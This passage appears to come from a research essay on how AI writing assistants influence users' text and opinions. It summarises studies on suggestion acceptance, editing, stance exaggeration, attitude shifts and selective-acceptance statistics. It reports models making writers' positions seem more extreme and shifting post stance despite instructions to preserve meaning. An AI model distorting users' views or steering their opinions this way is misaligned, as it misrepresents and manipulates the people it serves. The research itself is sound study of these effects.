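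Even here, agreement influenced students' decisions. Among the students who rejected the invented theory, 24 explained that it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Only 14 students mentioned that the theory might be false. If the same invention had supported their argument, some of the 18 might well have accepted it. Disagreement can thus protect users from a false claim they never checked. Users who like the conclusion lack this protection, so we might expect an assistant's errors to survive most often in the writing of people who share its leanings.

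A task that doesn't involve opinion avoids this overlap. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), participants extracted figures for greenhouse gas emissions from tables in company reports. They saw an answer labelled as the AI's, which the researchers had sometimes deliberately made wrong. The correct figure was in the table, so someone who accepted a wrong one is very unlikely to have done so out of political sympathy. The researchers had also surveyed participants' attitudes to AI a week earlier, before the suggestions could affect them. But copying a number is much simpler than writing a letter, where a suggestion can be accurate but one-sided, which checking the facts would not reveal.

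If Maria stops checking the assistant's suggestions, her letter will pick up its mistakes as well as its slant, including sentences that both she and her opponents would have rejected if they had checked them.

### Expertise

More experienced users seem to trust AI suggestions less. In the abstract-editing experiment, Hazra and colleagues found that authors with doctorates edited the AI-written text more extensively than less experienced authors did. The researchers could not assign doctorates at random, so people with and without them may also have differed in age, confidence or familiarity with AI. The amount of editing is also weak evidence of its purpose, since an expert might rewrite half an abstract for style without changing any of its claims.

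Writing skill and knowledge of the subject may affect accepted text differently. Bhat and colleagues interviewed a trained writer who resented nearly all the suggestions. The writer wanted to begin with an overview, but the assistant went straight to examples. Such a writer would reject badly placed sentences whichever side they supported, so the document would contain less of the assistant's text but not necessarily a different balance of opinion.

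Users who know a subject can check an assistant's claims against what they know. Some students recognised that the theory was invented because it conflicted with what they already knew about learning. Tao and colleagues did not measure students' prior knowledge, so they can't say how much it helped, but they point out that asking for reasons may mainly benefit students who already know the material.

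Rejections based on this kind of expertise can look like political disagreement. Suppose a transport planner who supports closing the high street uses the assistant to write a letter, and the assistant's arguments for the closure contain more factual errors than its arguments against. The planner would reject many of the supportive suggestions because they are wrong. Someone who saw only the accepted text might conclude that the planner had doubts about the closure, or that the assistant had offered few arguments for it. A supporter who knew less about traffic might accept the suggestions the planner rejected, and the resulting letter would give a more accurate impression of what the assistant had offered.

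## What users' edits change and what they leave

Users can still edit a suggestion after accepting it. If they corrected everything they disagreed with, their edits would remove the assistant's lean from the accepted text and leave only opinions they held anyway. In practice, users edit much less than that, and many of their edits don't change the opinion a sentence expresses.

### Wording, strength and position

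Suppose Maria accepts the suggested sentence "Closing the high street would be good for the town." Changing "the town" to "our town" would alter only the wording. Changing "would be good" to "would probably be good" would weaken the claim, and replacing "good" with "bad" would reverse it. Each edit adds or changes one word, so the amount of text a user changes is a poor measure of how much the stated opinion changes.

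How much edits change a measure of values also depends on its scale. Suppose writers accept 100 sentences in favour of the closure, each scoring 1 on the three-point scale that Jakesch and colleagues used. They then reword 30, weaken 15 and reverse 5. The average falls only from 1 to 0.9, because a weakened sentence still counts as favourable. On a finer scale that scores weakened sentences 0.5, it falls to 0.825. Although the writers changed half of the sentences, most of the lean remains on either scale.

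Sometimes the final text doesn't show what an edit meant to the person who made it. Bhat and colleagues describe a participant who deleted "overall" from the suggestion "overall, social media is good for society" because they weren't sure that the positives outweighed the negatives. The researchers treat this as a move to a more qualified position. But the remaining words are at least as favourable on their face, and a reader can't detect the doubt behind the deletion.

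Other participants swapped "however" for "but" or shortened sentences to sound more like themselves. They often kept the suggestion's central framing, and one described the result as "the same ideas, but just written differently". If Maria rewrites the line about families entirely in her own words, she still writes about safety where she might have written about shops. A researcher who counted surviving words would credit her with the whole sentence, although the assistant supplied its subject.

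Nineteen interviews can't show how common each kind of edit is, but there are counts from medicine. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classified 713 edits to notes that AI systems had drafted from conversations between clinicians and patients. An edit could fall into several categories. Forty per cent concerned tests and procedures, 30% concerned symptoms, and only 4.1% changed how certain a statement sounded, for example from "due to" to "likely due to".

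The sample contained only notes that clinicians had edited, and the researchers didn't have the recordings. The figure may therefore be low because few drafts were overconfident, or because clinicians left many overconfident statements unchanged. Clinical notes also contain more facts to correct than a letter to a newspaper would.

Users who object to the same sentence may deal with it differently. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine eye doctors in India answer common questions about cataract surgery, some of them by revising drafts from GPT-4o. One draft wrongly told patients that the operation involves no needle in the eye. One doctor changed the answer to yes, while another had the sentence removed. Someone would have to compare the drafts with the finished answers to find both objections, because the finished answers alone show only the first.

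### What readers saw after the writers had edited

Röttger and colleagues tested whether editing brings political writing back to the writer's own opinion. Their main study compared writers' own paragraphs with AI versions. In it, 1,501 UK adults each wrote about three propositions drawn from a pool of 100. They had to edit the AI version until they felt it reflected their opinion, then choose which of the two paragraphs they would use to explain that opinion to someone. About ten readers, from a separate group of 10,017, rated each paragraph blind.

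Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and usually changed very little. The median edited paragraph scored 0.96 for similarity to the AI draft, where 1 means identical. Writers preferred the AI version in 63% of the 4,503 cases, preferred their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest.

Readers formed different impressions of the same people from the two texts. When writers had used AI, they seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic, on scales from 0 to 100. They also seemed slightly less angry. The largest difference, 23.4 points, was in how informative the writing seemed.

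These figures include the writers' edits, but the results held when Röttger and colleagues used the unedited drafts, so the edits can't have done much to reverse the shift. A shift of 4.5 points might not change how one reader sees one letter, but it runs in the same direction across thousands of paragraphs, so collecting more of them would not average it out. The shift is in how strong an opinion seems, and does not show that the models favoured one side.

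The effect also varies widely around these averages. People whose own paragraphs were at the 10th percentile for apparent confidence gained 18.3 points with AI, while those at the 90th gained 2.6. If Maria's own letter is hesitant, an assisted version may therefore misrepresent her more than it would a neighbour who is already sure.

### Endorsement or insufficient checking

Writers may leave a paragraph unedited because they endorse it or because they haven't checked it properly. There is a reasonable case for endorsement in Röttger and colleagues' study. The writers had already written a paragraph themselves, so choosing the AI version saved them no work. Of those who chose it, 52% said they did so because it reflected their opinion better, which amounts to about a third of all the paragraphs in the study. People with half-formed arguments would plausibly recognise a better statement of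 what they meant.

However, the researchers also compared readers' impressions with the writers' descriptions of themselves on the same questions, and AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. Text that expressed people's opinions better should have made them more accurate. Perhaps writers meant that the AI paragraph gave their reasons more fully, and overlooked or forgave that it sounded more certain than they were.

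Writers did not welcome the change in tone when the researchers asked about it in general. On a scale where 0 is strong disagreement and 50 is ambivalence, their average agreement was 35 with a statement that they were okay with AI making their political positions seem more extreme. The average was 81 for AI making their writing clearer.

To find out whether people were unaware of the problem, Röttger and colleagues ran a second study with 669 new writers. Before they edited and again before they chose, some saw a warning about unwelcome changes, such as AI's tendency to make political opinions seem more extreme. Others saw a warning about welcome changes, such as greater clarity, or about both kinds. The control group, which saw no warning, edited 23% of paragraphs and strictly preferred the AI version in 58% of cases. No warning reliably changed either figure.

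Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of possible distortions is unlikely to explain the preference for AI text. That seems right, although with 154 to 185 writers per warning, the study could have missed a change of a few percentage points. But writers who know that AI tends to exaggerate may still not notice when a particular paragraph does. Maria could read the warning, look over her letter and still miss that "mildly against" had become "firmly against".

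People seem to have trouble seeing what remains of the assistant in a text they have edited. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to write texts such as wedding vows and apology letters, some alone and some by editing an AI draft until it reflected their personal style. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, as measured by a model trained to recognise authors, but the edited texts remained closer to the AI's style than to their editors' unassisted writing. Participants still felt that the edited texts represented them just as well as what they had written alone.

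Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may have removed the signs of AI writing they knew about, such as dashes and stock words, and missed the rest. Or they may have noticed the remaining features but not considered them important to their style. The authorship model might also have exaggerated the gap, since people's unassisted texts came from different writing tasks.

The same study found that an edited text resembled other people's edited texts more than its own editor's unassisted writing. People made fairly individual changes but left in the same features. If opinions behave like style, which the study didn't test, pooling many users' texts would tend to average out their edits and preserve whatever they all left unchanged.

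A better experiment could separate endorsement from weak checking by randomly giving writers either a strong or a mild version of the same argument. Suppose 77% leave the strong version unedited and 77% leave the mild one unedited. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so at least 54% of writers would have left whichever version they received unedited (77 + 77 − 100). For those people, an unedited paragraph is no evidence of how strongly they hold the view. If people with mild opinions instead softened the strong version and kept the mild one, an unedited draft would be much better evidence of how strongly the writer holds the view.

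Some writers might leave either version because they don't care about the difference. To identify them, the researchers could show each writer how readers had understood the paragraph, then let them edit it again. If Maria placed herself at 35 out of 100 on the closure and learned that readers placed her at 20, she might revise the letter, which would suggest she had missed the exaggeration. If she left it unchanged, she would at least be accepting the exaggeration knowingly. Writers would also need feedback on accurate paragraphs, or they might take the feedback as a request to change something.

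### Doctors' replies to patients

Doctors are responsible for the advice they give, so they have more reason to check a draft than volunteers in an online study do, and they also know the subject. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, compared the three texts needed to judge what editing does: the AI's draft, the doctor's edited version and a reply written without help. Six cancer doctors first answered simulated patient messages as they normally would, then edited GPT-4 drafts until they considered them fit to send.

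The unaided replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. Two other doctors recorded which of ten kinds of content each reply contained, such as an instruction to come in or advice on managing symptoms at home. The content of the edited replies differed clearly from that of the unaided ones, but the researchers detected no difference from the drafts.

Effort may explain part of this. A busy doctor may leave out educational material because it takes time to type, but gladly keep it when a draft includes it. Effort explains less about instructions to come in for an examination, which take only a few words. The drafts included these instructions less often than the unaided replies did. Deciding how readily to call a patient in is partly a judgement about caution, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors adopted the model's assessment instead of using its prose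 to express their own.

The doctors' replies were also more alike in content when they edited the same draft than when they wrote unaided. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.10 for the unaided replies and 0.52 for the edited ones. This similarity may be good for patients if the draft is sound, but it removes much of the evidence about what individual doctors think.

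Planting errors in AI drafts tests more directly whether users check them, as it did with the data science students. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of them faulty. The doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one addressed all four, yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

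A doctor can also notice advice they disagree with and leave it in. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, doctors changed only 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit directly. One said he would have told patients to wait two weeks after surgery before washing their hair, but he left a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong". The finished answer doesn't show whether he disagreed with the draft, agreed with it or failed to read it, and only asking him revealed that he disagreed. If many of his colleagues did the same, researchers studying the hospital's replies would wrongly conclude that its doctors agreed on one week.

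Experiments like these may understate how selective doctors are in ordinary work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a large New York health system used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in hospital pilots, and that drafts nearly always needed some editing before clinicians sent them.

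Clinicians seem to keep most of the text in the drafts they use. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that, at another hospital, clinicians who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of its words. That figure excludes the drafts they discarded, so it is weak evidence of how often they objected. In settings like these, people probably do much of the filtering when they decide whether to use a draft, before they edit it.

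Users also differ widely in how much they edit. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in AI-drafted visit notes, but the averages for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Notes from the lightest editors would therefore be much better evidence of how the AI drafts than notes from the heaviest editors, which would mostly reflect the doctors.

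### Changing the draft before the user sees it

If users don't remove a distortion, a developer could try to remove it first. Röttger and colleagues tried to stop models from exaggerating political positions in a third study, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers. They gave the models only bullet points, the input that had produced the most exaggeration. Without any intervention, the AI paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme.

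The simplest remedy was a 113-word instruction that told the model about the problem and asked it not to distort the writer's position. With the instruction, the distortion fell to 6.2 points, a drop that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). The instruction may have helped a little, but most of the exaggeration remained.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that models asked to improve people's social media posts shifted the posts' stance even when told to preserve the meaning. The shifts correlated moderately (0.41) with the opinions the models gave when asked directly, but there were exceptions. For example, the models expressed a positive opinion of atheism but tended to move posts against it.

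Röttger and colleagues had more success with reranking, in which a system generates several drafts and picks one by a chosen standard. They trained two reward models, which are models that score text, on the readers' ratings from the main study. One predicted the stance that readers would see in a draft, *p*. The other used the writer's bullet points to predict the stance that readers would see in the writer's own paragraph, *q*. Both ran from 0 to 100. The system then calculated how much further the draft was from the midpoint:

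δ = |*p* − 50| − |*q* − 50|

It multiplied the size of each draft's δ by 0.688 if the draft was more extreme than the writer, or by 0.448 if it was more moderate, and chose the draft with the lowest result. The weights reflect how many writers in the main study objected to each kind of distortion.

Suppose the system predicts that Maria's own paragraph would read as 35, mildly against the closure. A draft at 20 is 15 points too extreme and scores 10.3, while a draft at 42 is 7 points too moderate and scores 3.1, so the system would choose the draft at 42. However, a draft at 65 would score a perfect 0 even though it supports the closure. Drafts based on Maria's own reasons should seldom read as 65, but the formula alone would not prevent this.

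Reranking cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but it also lowered the share of cases in which writers strictly preferred the AI version from 59% to 49%. This is probably because writers who seemed more extreme to readers also tended to seem more confident and clearer, and reranking reduced the gains in confidence and clarity by about 27% each. Writers liked those gains, so a developer tuning an assistant to maximise acceptance would have a reason to leave the exaggeration in.

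The writers chose the reranked paragraphs less often, even though those paragraphs came closer to how strongly the writers had stated their own case. This also undermines the natural assumption that users accept more suggestions from an assistant whose views are closer to theirs.

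## How suggestions affect text without being accepted

Deleting every accepted word from a log of Maria's session might not recover her own views, because the suggestions she read could also have influenced the words she typed. In the social media experiment, according to Bhat and colleagues, the median participant with an assistant accepted 28 words of a 112-word post, and typed the other 84 while reading suggestions. They also simulated when suggestions would have appeared to the control group, and found that they would have been on screen for at least 37 seconds less than in the assisted groups, apparently because people with an assistant stopped to consider its suggestions.

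### From a rejected suggestion to the user's own sentence

Even if Maria rejects "make the town centre safer for families", the suggestion may have brought up a topic she hadn't considered. One person Bhat and colleagues interviewed said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own.

A suggestion can also supply the terms in which a user weighs a question. Another interviewee said that a suggestion half convinced them that social media had more disadvantages than advantages, and that they then thought less about the advantages. A user could type every word themselves and still be judging the question in the assistant's terms.

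Some users rephrase a suggestion in their own words. One interviewee rejected a suggestion and then wanted to put their own "spin" on it. A log would record a rejection followed by text the user wrote, although the idea came from the assistant.

Other users argue against the suggestions. Two interviewees who disagreed with the assistant's positive suggestions wrote negatively about the same subjects. The assistant moved them toward its topic but away from its opinion. If ten people reject the line about families, and six then write a sentence praising the closure for its safety while four write one disputing that it would be safer, all ten are writing about safety, but their average stance on a scale from −1 to 1 is only 0.2. A study that measured only stance could miss most of the assistant's influence.

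Accepted suggestions also affect the text users write themselves. One interviewee accepted two rather generic sentences about social media, then felt they should explain how social media connects people and wrote about their own experience. The experience was real and the words were theirs, but they might not have mentioned it without the suggestions.

Asking users what influenced them doesn't solve the problem. The same interviewee said they weren't influenced, because they had turned down some suggestions. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, only 34% of the people whose views matched the assistant's said that it had inspired or changed their argument, as did about 20% of those whose views didn't match.

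### Topics in 1,291 sessions

To look for these effects on a larger scale, Bhat and colleagues analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from that experiment, using topics as a stand-in for ideas. A language model proposed topics for a sample of the text, and the researchers grouped these into 20 broader topics, such as "Addiction and distraction" and "Global connectivity & networks". GPT-4o then assigned these topics to each burst of writing between two pauses and to the suggestions that followed it.

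Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied people's odds of writing about it by 3.97, or by 1.65 when counting only text they wrote themselves. If 20% of people write about a topic without seeing a suggestion on it, these ratios mean that about 50% would write about it after seeing one, and about 29% would write something of their own on it.

Each additional suggestion on a topic was also associated with 4.43 more words about it in the finished post, 1.95 of which the writer typed. Counting only accepted words would therefore miss about 44% of the extra text.

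The 1.95 words don't all come from people who rejected the suggestion. They include explanations of accepted sentences, like the interviewee's personal experience, as well as retyped suggestions and counterarguments. The figure covers self-written text in sessions where suggestions appeared, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a rejected suggestion.

### Which way the association runs

These figures would show influence if suggestions appeared at random, but the suggestions depend on what the user has written. Someone already writing about addiction will probably see suggestions about addiction. Bhat and colleagues totalled the words and suggestions over each session, so a sentence the user typed before the first suggestion on its topic still contributes to the association.

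An assistant that continues what people have typed could produce a large odds ratio without influencing them. Suppose 100 people write about the high street with an assistant that has no effect on what they write, and 20 of them write about safety. Because the assistant continues what people have typed, it shows a safety suggestion to 15 of those 20 and to 30 of the other 80. The odds of writing about safety are then 15 to 30 among the 45 people who saw a safety suggestion and 5 to 50 among the 55 who didn't. The odds ratio is 5, which is higher than the one in the logs.

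Popular topics could also strengthen the association, even if nobody read the suggestions. People who write about social media often mention keeping in touch with friends, and both the positive and the critical assistant suggested it. Bhat and colleagues' regressions don't adjust for how often people would raise each topic anyway.

Bhat and colleagues describe their work as "not strictly causal", but the same logs allow a better comparison, between users randomly assigned to the positive assistant and those assigned to the critical one. Random assignment should have given the two groups the same interests on average before they started. The positive assistant offered more about global connections and access to information, the critical one offered more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and the users' posts differed in the same way. Users' text also shaped the suggestions within each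 session, but while that feedback could have enlarged a difference between the groups, it couldn't have created one without some influence from the assistants.

This comparison covers whole posts, including accepted text. An equivalent test for self-written text would compare the two groups' own words, topic by topic. Bhat and colleagues ran a similar test, a regression across the 40 combinations of topic and assistant. When a topic's share of the suggestions was one percentage point higher, its share of the finished posts was 0.64 points higher, and the share taken up by writers' own words on it was 0.24 points higher. Popular topics still inflate both figures, because the regression compares topics with each other as well as one assistant with the other.

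A smaller experiment by Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023), reported in *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, provides more direct evidence. They asked people to introduce themselves to potential guests on a hospitality website, and randomly assigned each person one of three versions of GPT-2, an early language model, to help. They had trained one version on sentences about hobbies and interests, one on work and education, and one on hosting guests.

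| Average words written about | Hobbies version | Work version | Hosting version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and interests | 19.6 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| Work and education | 5.6 | 14.3 | 6.2 |
| Hosting guests | 37.5 | 28.8 | 40.7 |

The differences were large for hobbies and work but smaller for hosting, probably because the website gave everyone a reason to write about hosting.

Accepted text doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. A regression that let the effect vary with the number of accepted words estimates that people who accepted nothing still wrote 9.9 more words about their interests with the hobbies version than with the work version. This estimate is less reliable than the averages in the table because the version could affect whether people accept suggestions, so those who accept nothing from one version may differ from those who accept nothing from another. The researchers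 who labelled the topics also knew which version each person had used, which could have biased their labels. Even so, people's existing interests are unlikely to explain these results, because random assignment should have balanced those interests across versions.

Topic labels can't show whether people also borrow wording. Measuring that requires a baseline for overlap, because any two people who write about the same thing will share some words. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people write about an O. Henry short story and compared every response with a fixed AI text, whether or not the writer had seen it. Responses from people who had seen a complete AI answer were closer to it in wording and sentiment than responses from people who hadn't seen it. This comparison removes the overlap that comes from discussing the same story, but some of the remaining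 similarity may come from direct copying.

### Attitudes after biased autocomplete

If a suggestion changes what Maria thinks, it can affect everything she writes afterwards, including sentences for which the assistant suggests nothing. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested for such changes in two experiments with 2,582 participants in total (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*).

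In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. They then answered survey questions about testing, mixed with unrelated ones to disguise the survey's purpose. According to Dolan, on a five-point scale, people who had used the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group.

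To check whether the assistant had changed opinions just by telling people things they didn't know, Williams-Ceci and colleagues had a third group read a list of the AI's arguments in favor of testing, then write without autocomplete. This group's opinions moved less than those of people who had used the assistant, so the arguments alone don't account for the full effect. The researchers attribute part of the difference to people incorporating the assistant's views into their own writing. That fits the result, but the third group also read the list only once, before writing, while autocomplete users kept getting suggestions as they decided what to say next.

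The second experiment recorded people's opinions weeks before each of them wrote about one of four topics: the death penalty, fracking, genetically modified organisms or voting rights for felons. The assistant now ran on GPT-4. According to a Cornell press release, *AI assistants can sway writers’ attitudes, even when they’re watching for bias* (2026), its suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms and conservative on the other two topics. Opinions moved towards the assistant's side, but not in the control group. The effect therefore wasn't limited to one topic or one political direction.

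Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote didn't reduce the shift, and neither did telling others about it immediately afterwards. The warnings may have failed because people who know an assistant is biased still can't tell which arguments they would have thought of without it. Most people also saw little to guard against. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

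Dolan reports that opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions, which is the most relevant result for self-written text. This would be strong evidence of an exposure effect, but it's not clear that the researchers tested these people separately. In the interview with Dolan, Williams-Ceci says that attitudes shifted "even including" those who accepted nothing. Science News and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* likewise describe a shift in a group that includes them.

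An average shift can include people who didn't change. If the 70% who accepted something moved by 0.65 points and the other 30% didn't move at all, the overall shift would be about 0.46 points. A separate result for the 30% would be more informative, but they aren't a random sample, because people choose whether to accept suggestions.

A preprint of the same work, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, adds that the opinions in people's essays also moved towards the assistant's position. Because the essays include accepted suggestions, this doesn't show how much the sentences people wrote themselves changed.

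### A conversation with no persuasive aim

All of these assistants were deliberately biased towards one side or topic. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, studied models that had no instruction to favour one. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes the city they live in now. Each participant advised on three dilemmas and completed part of a standard values questionnaire after each.

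Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to help people reason without recommending an action or advocating any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

The questionnaire asked people how much they resembled short descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues subtracted the average rating for social values, such as tradition and concern for others, from the average for personal ones, such as independence and achievement. Compared with the group that read the fixed text, this score rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. Most of the change came from people placing more importance on success and power. By the third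 dilemma, the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, which could easily be due to chance.

A model may therefore affect people's priorities without taking a side, although the experiment can't show which part of the conversation was responsible. The people who chatted spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the second dilemma. The models could also raise new considerations, whereas the fixed text avoided doing so. The extra time or the new considerations might have had the same effect even if the models' messages favored neither side.

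Rahman and colleagues link the direction of the shift to earlier evidence that commercial models express values typical of Western, educated and wealthy populations. This link is plausible, but a change in users' values is weak evidence of a model's own values. To establish the link, someone would need to score the messages in these conversations for personal and social values and check whether people whose messages leaned more towards personal values shifted further.

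The written advice shows why acceptance records can be misleading. Participants couldn't paste into the editor, so they typed every word of their advice, and the usual count would put their reliance share at zero. Yet the advice shared more vocabulary with the model's messages to them than with its messages to someone else about the same dilemma. The difference was five to seven percentage points of the distinct content words in the advice. The longest shared sequences averaged only about one and a half content words, so people weren't reproducing whole sentences.

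Some of that overlap may have started with the participants. If Maria asked a model about the partner's feelings, it would probably discuss them, and she would probably mention them in her advice whether or not the reply influenced her. Comparing her advice with another person's conversation doesn't remove this possibility, because the other person may have asked about something else. The evidence that people took ideas from the model, which comes from shared vocabulary, is therefore weaker than the evidence that the conversations changed their questionnaire answers, which comes from random assignment. Rahman and colleagues also didn't score which side the advice favoured, so the change in priorities may not have changed what people recommended.

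If Maria answers a survey about her views just after a session, her answers may include a temporary effect of the conversation. Surveying her later might avoid this for value priorities, which had largely returned to their earlier level within one task, but perhaps not for her opinion of the closure. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term changes, and no one knows how long those last.

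## How selective acceptance distorts estimates of the assistant's values

Users tend to accept suggestions they agree with, so accepted text is a biased sample of the text the assistant offers. Someone who judged the assistant by its accepted text would therefore usually misjudge which way it leans, even if its suggestions had no effect on the sentences users write themselves.

### From offered to accepted text

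Suppose a share *q* of the suggestions favour closing the high street and the rest oppose it. Users accept the favourable ones at a rate *r*₁ and the opposing ones at a rate *r*₀. Out of *N* suggestions, they accept *Nqr*₁ in favour and *N*(1 − *q*)*r*₀ against. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that an accepted suggestion is favourable:

accepted odds = *q*/(1 − *q*) × *r*₁/*r*₀

The first fraction is the odds among offered suggestions, and the second is the distortion. Accepted text has the same balance as offered text only when the two acceptance rates are equal. The distortion depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so rates of 4% and 2% distort the estimate as much as 80% and 40%.

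A hypothetical assistant offers one suggestion for every sentence of a letter about the closure. Seventy per cent of its suggestions favour the closure, whatever the user has already written. Supporters and opponents of the closure both accept 40% of the suggestions that agree with them and 10% of those that don't. When users reject a suggestion, they write a sentence expressing their own view.

The assistant offers the same mix of suggestions in two towns, with 70% favouring the closure (odds of 2.33). In the supportive town, where 80% of the writers favour the closure, users accept 34% of favourable suggestions (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%) and 16% of opposing ones. This raises the odds to 4.96, so 83% of the accepted text favours the closure. In the sceptical town, where only 20% of the writers favour it, the two acceptance rates are reversed, and 52% of the accepted text favours the closure.

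If supporters and opponents were equal in number, users would accept 25% of both favourable and unfavourable suggestions, and 70% of the accepted text would be favourable, the same share as in the assistant's suggestions. Each user would be as selective as before, but their biases would cancel out. We therefore can't infer the size or direction of the bias in a pooled sample from evidence that individuals prefer suggestions that match their views, unless we also know who the users are.

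Collecting more letters would not correct the distortion from selective acceptance. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) examined a Facebook survey of about 250,000 Americans a week that overestimated vaccination by 17 percentage points in May 2021. At one point its estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of ten people. A survey of about 1,000 people with more careful recruitment came much closer to the true rate.

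Bradley and colleagues write the error as a product of three terms:

error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*

Here *N* is the size of the population, *n* is the number of people observed, *σ* is the standard deviation of the quantity being estimated, and *ρ* is the correlation between that quantity and being observed. For accepted text in the supportive town, *ρ* is only 0.18, but the error is 0.18 × 1.58 × 0.46, or about 13 percentage points. A random sample of 12 offered suggestions would have the same typical error as a million accepted ones.

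### Why the same assistant seems to lean both ways

An analyst might instead compare finished letters with those of a control group. In the supportive town, 79% of sentences written with the assistant favour the closure, compared with 80% in the control group. In the sceptical town, the figures are 25% and 20%. The assistant therefore seems to lean slightly against the closure in the supportive town and towards it in the sceptical one.

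This happens because accepting a suggestion changes the balance of a letter only when the suggestion contradicts the user. A supporter who accepts a favourable sentence would otherwise have written a favourable one, so the 40% acceptance rate doesn't affect the result. Supporters accept an opposing suggestion for 3% of their sentences (30% × 10%), while opponents accept a favourable one for 7% of theirs. In the supportive town, four-fifths of the letters become 3 points less favourable and one-fifth become 7 points more favourable, for a net change of −1 point. In the sceptical town, the proportions are reversed and the net change is +5 points.

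If *s* is the share of supporters and *b* is the rate at which users accept suggestions they disagree with, the change is *b*(*q* − *s*). The assistant moves the letters a tenth of the way from the users' balance of opinion towards its own. The direction of the change shows whether the assistant is more favourable to the closure than its users are, but not whether it favours the closure overall. The comparison still correctly measures the assistant's effect on the letters.

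If we knew *s* and *b*, we could calculate the lean as 0.8 − 0.01/0.1 = 0.7. But dividing by 0.1 multiplies any error in the measured change by ten. Detecting a one-point change reliably would take about 25,000 sentences in each group, even if every sentence came from a different writer. The calculation also assumes that supporters and opponents are equally willing to accept suggestions they disagree with.

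In the social media experiment, Jakesch and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by making both assistants far more one-sided than the participants. A commercial assistant with a milder slant could easily fall between the views of two groups of users, as the invented assistant does.

### Extreme suggestions and softened claims

So far every favourable suggestion has counted the same, but users may be much less willing to accept the most extreme ones. Bhat and colleagues report that some interviewees rejected suggestions they found too opinionated, including one that an interviewee called "more negative than I wanted to be".

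Suppose 10 of every 100 suggestions in the supportive town are extreme arguments for the closure, such as a claim that its opponents don't care whether children are killed. Users accept only 1% of these, but accept enough of the milder ones to keep the overall acceptance rate for favourable suggestions at 34%. Only about one in 290 accepted suggestions is then extreme, compared with one in 10 of those offered. The accepted text still overstates how often the assistant favours the closure, but it omits nearly all of the assistant's extreme arguments.

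Users reject most suggestions that contain insults, false accusations or incitement, so the accepted text would barely change if an update doubled the number of these suggestions. An auditor looking for such content therefore needs to see the suggestions themselves. People read these suggestions before rejecting them, and the few who accept them may publish them.

Users don't always filter out stronger text, though. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, more extreme paragraphs also tended to seem clearer, so someone choosing the clearest version may end up with a stronger claim than they intended. Users may therefore reject an outrageous suggestion but accept one that is only somewhat too firm. Accepted text would then understate how extreme the assistant's worst output is and could overstate how firm its ordinary output is.

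Edits after acceptance can distort the estimate further. If each favourable sentence scores 1 and each opposing sentence −1, the offered text averages 0.4, and the text accepted in the sceptical town averages 0.05. If users then soften every accepted sentence that contradicts their own view, halving its score, the sceptical town's average falls to −0.07, and an assistant that favours the closure appears to oppose it slightly. In the supportive town, the same habit raises the average from 0.66 to 0.68, because users there mostly soften opposing sentences. In practice, editing probably has a smaller effect than acceptance, since people leave most AI text unedited and often change only the wording when they do edit it.

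### Users who choose their own assistant

Comparing two assistants by their accepted text can mislead if their users differ, and users seem to be sorting themselves by politics. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. This was true even when participants were paid for accurate answers. In the same experiment, 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred before.

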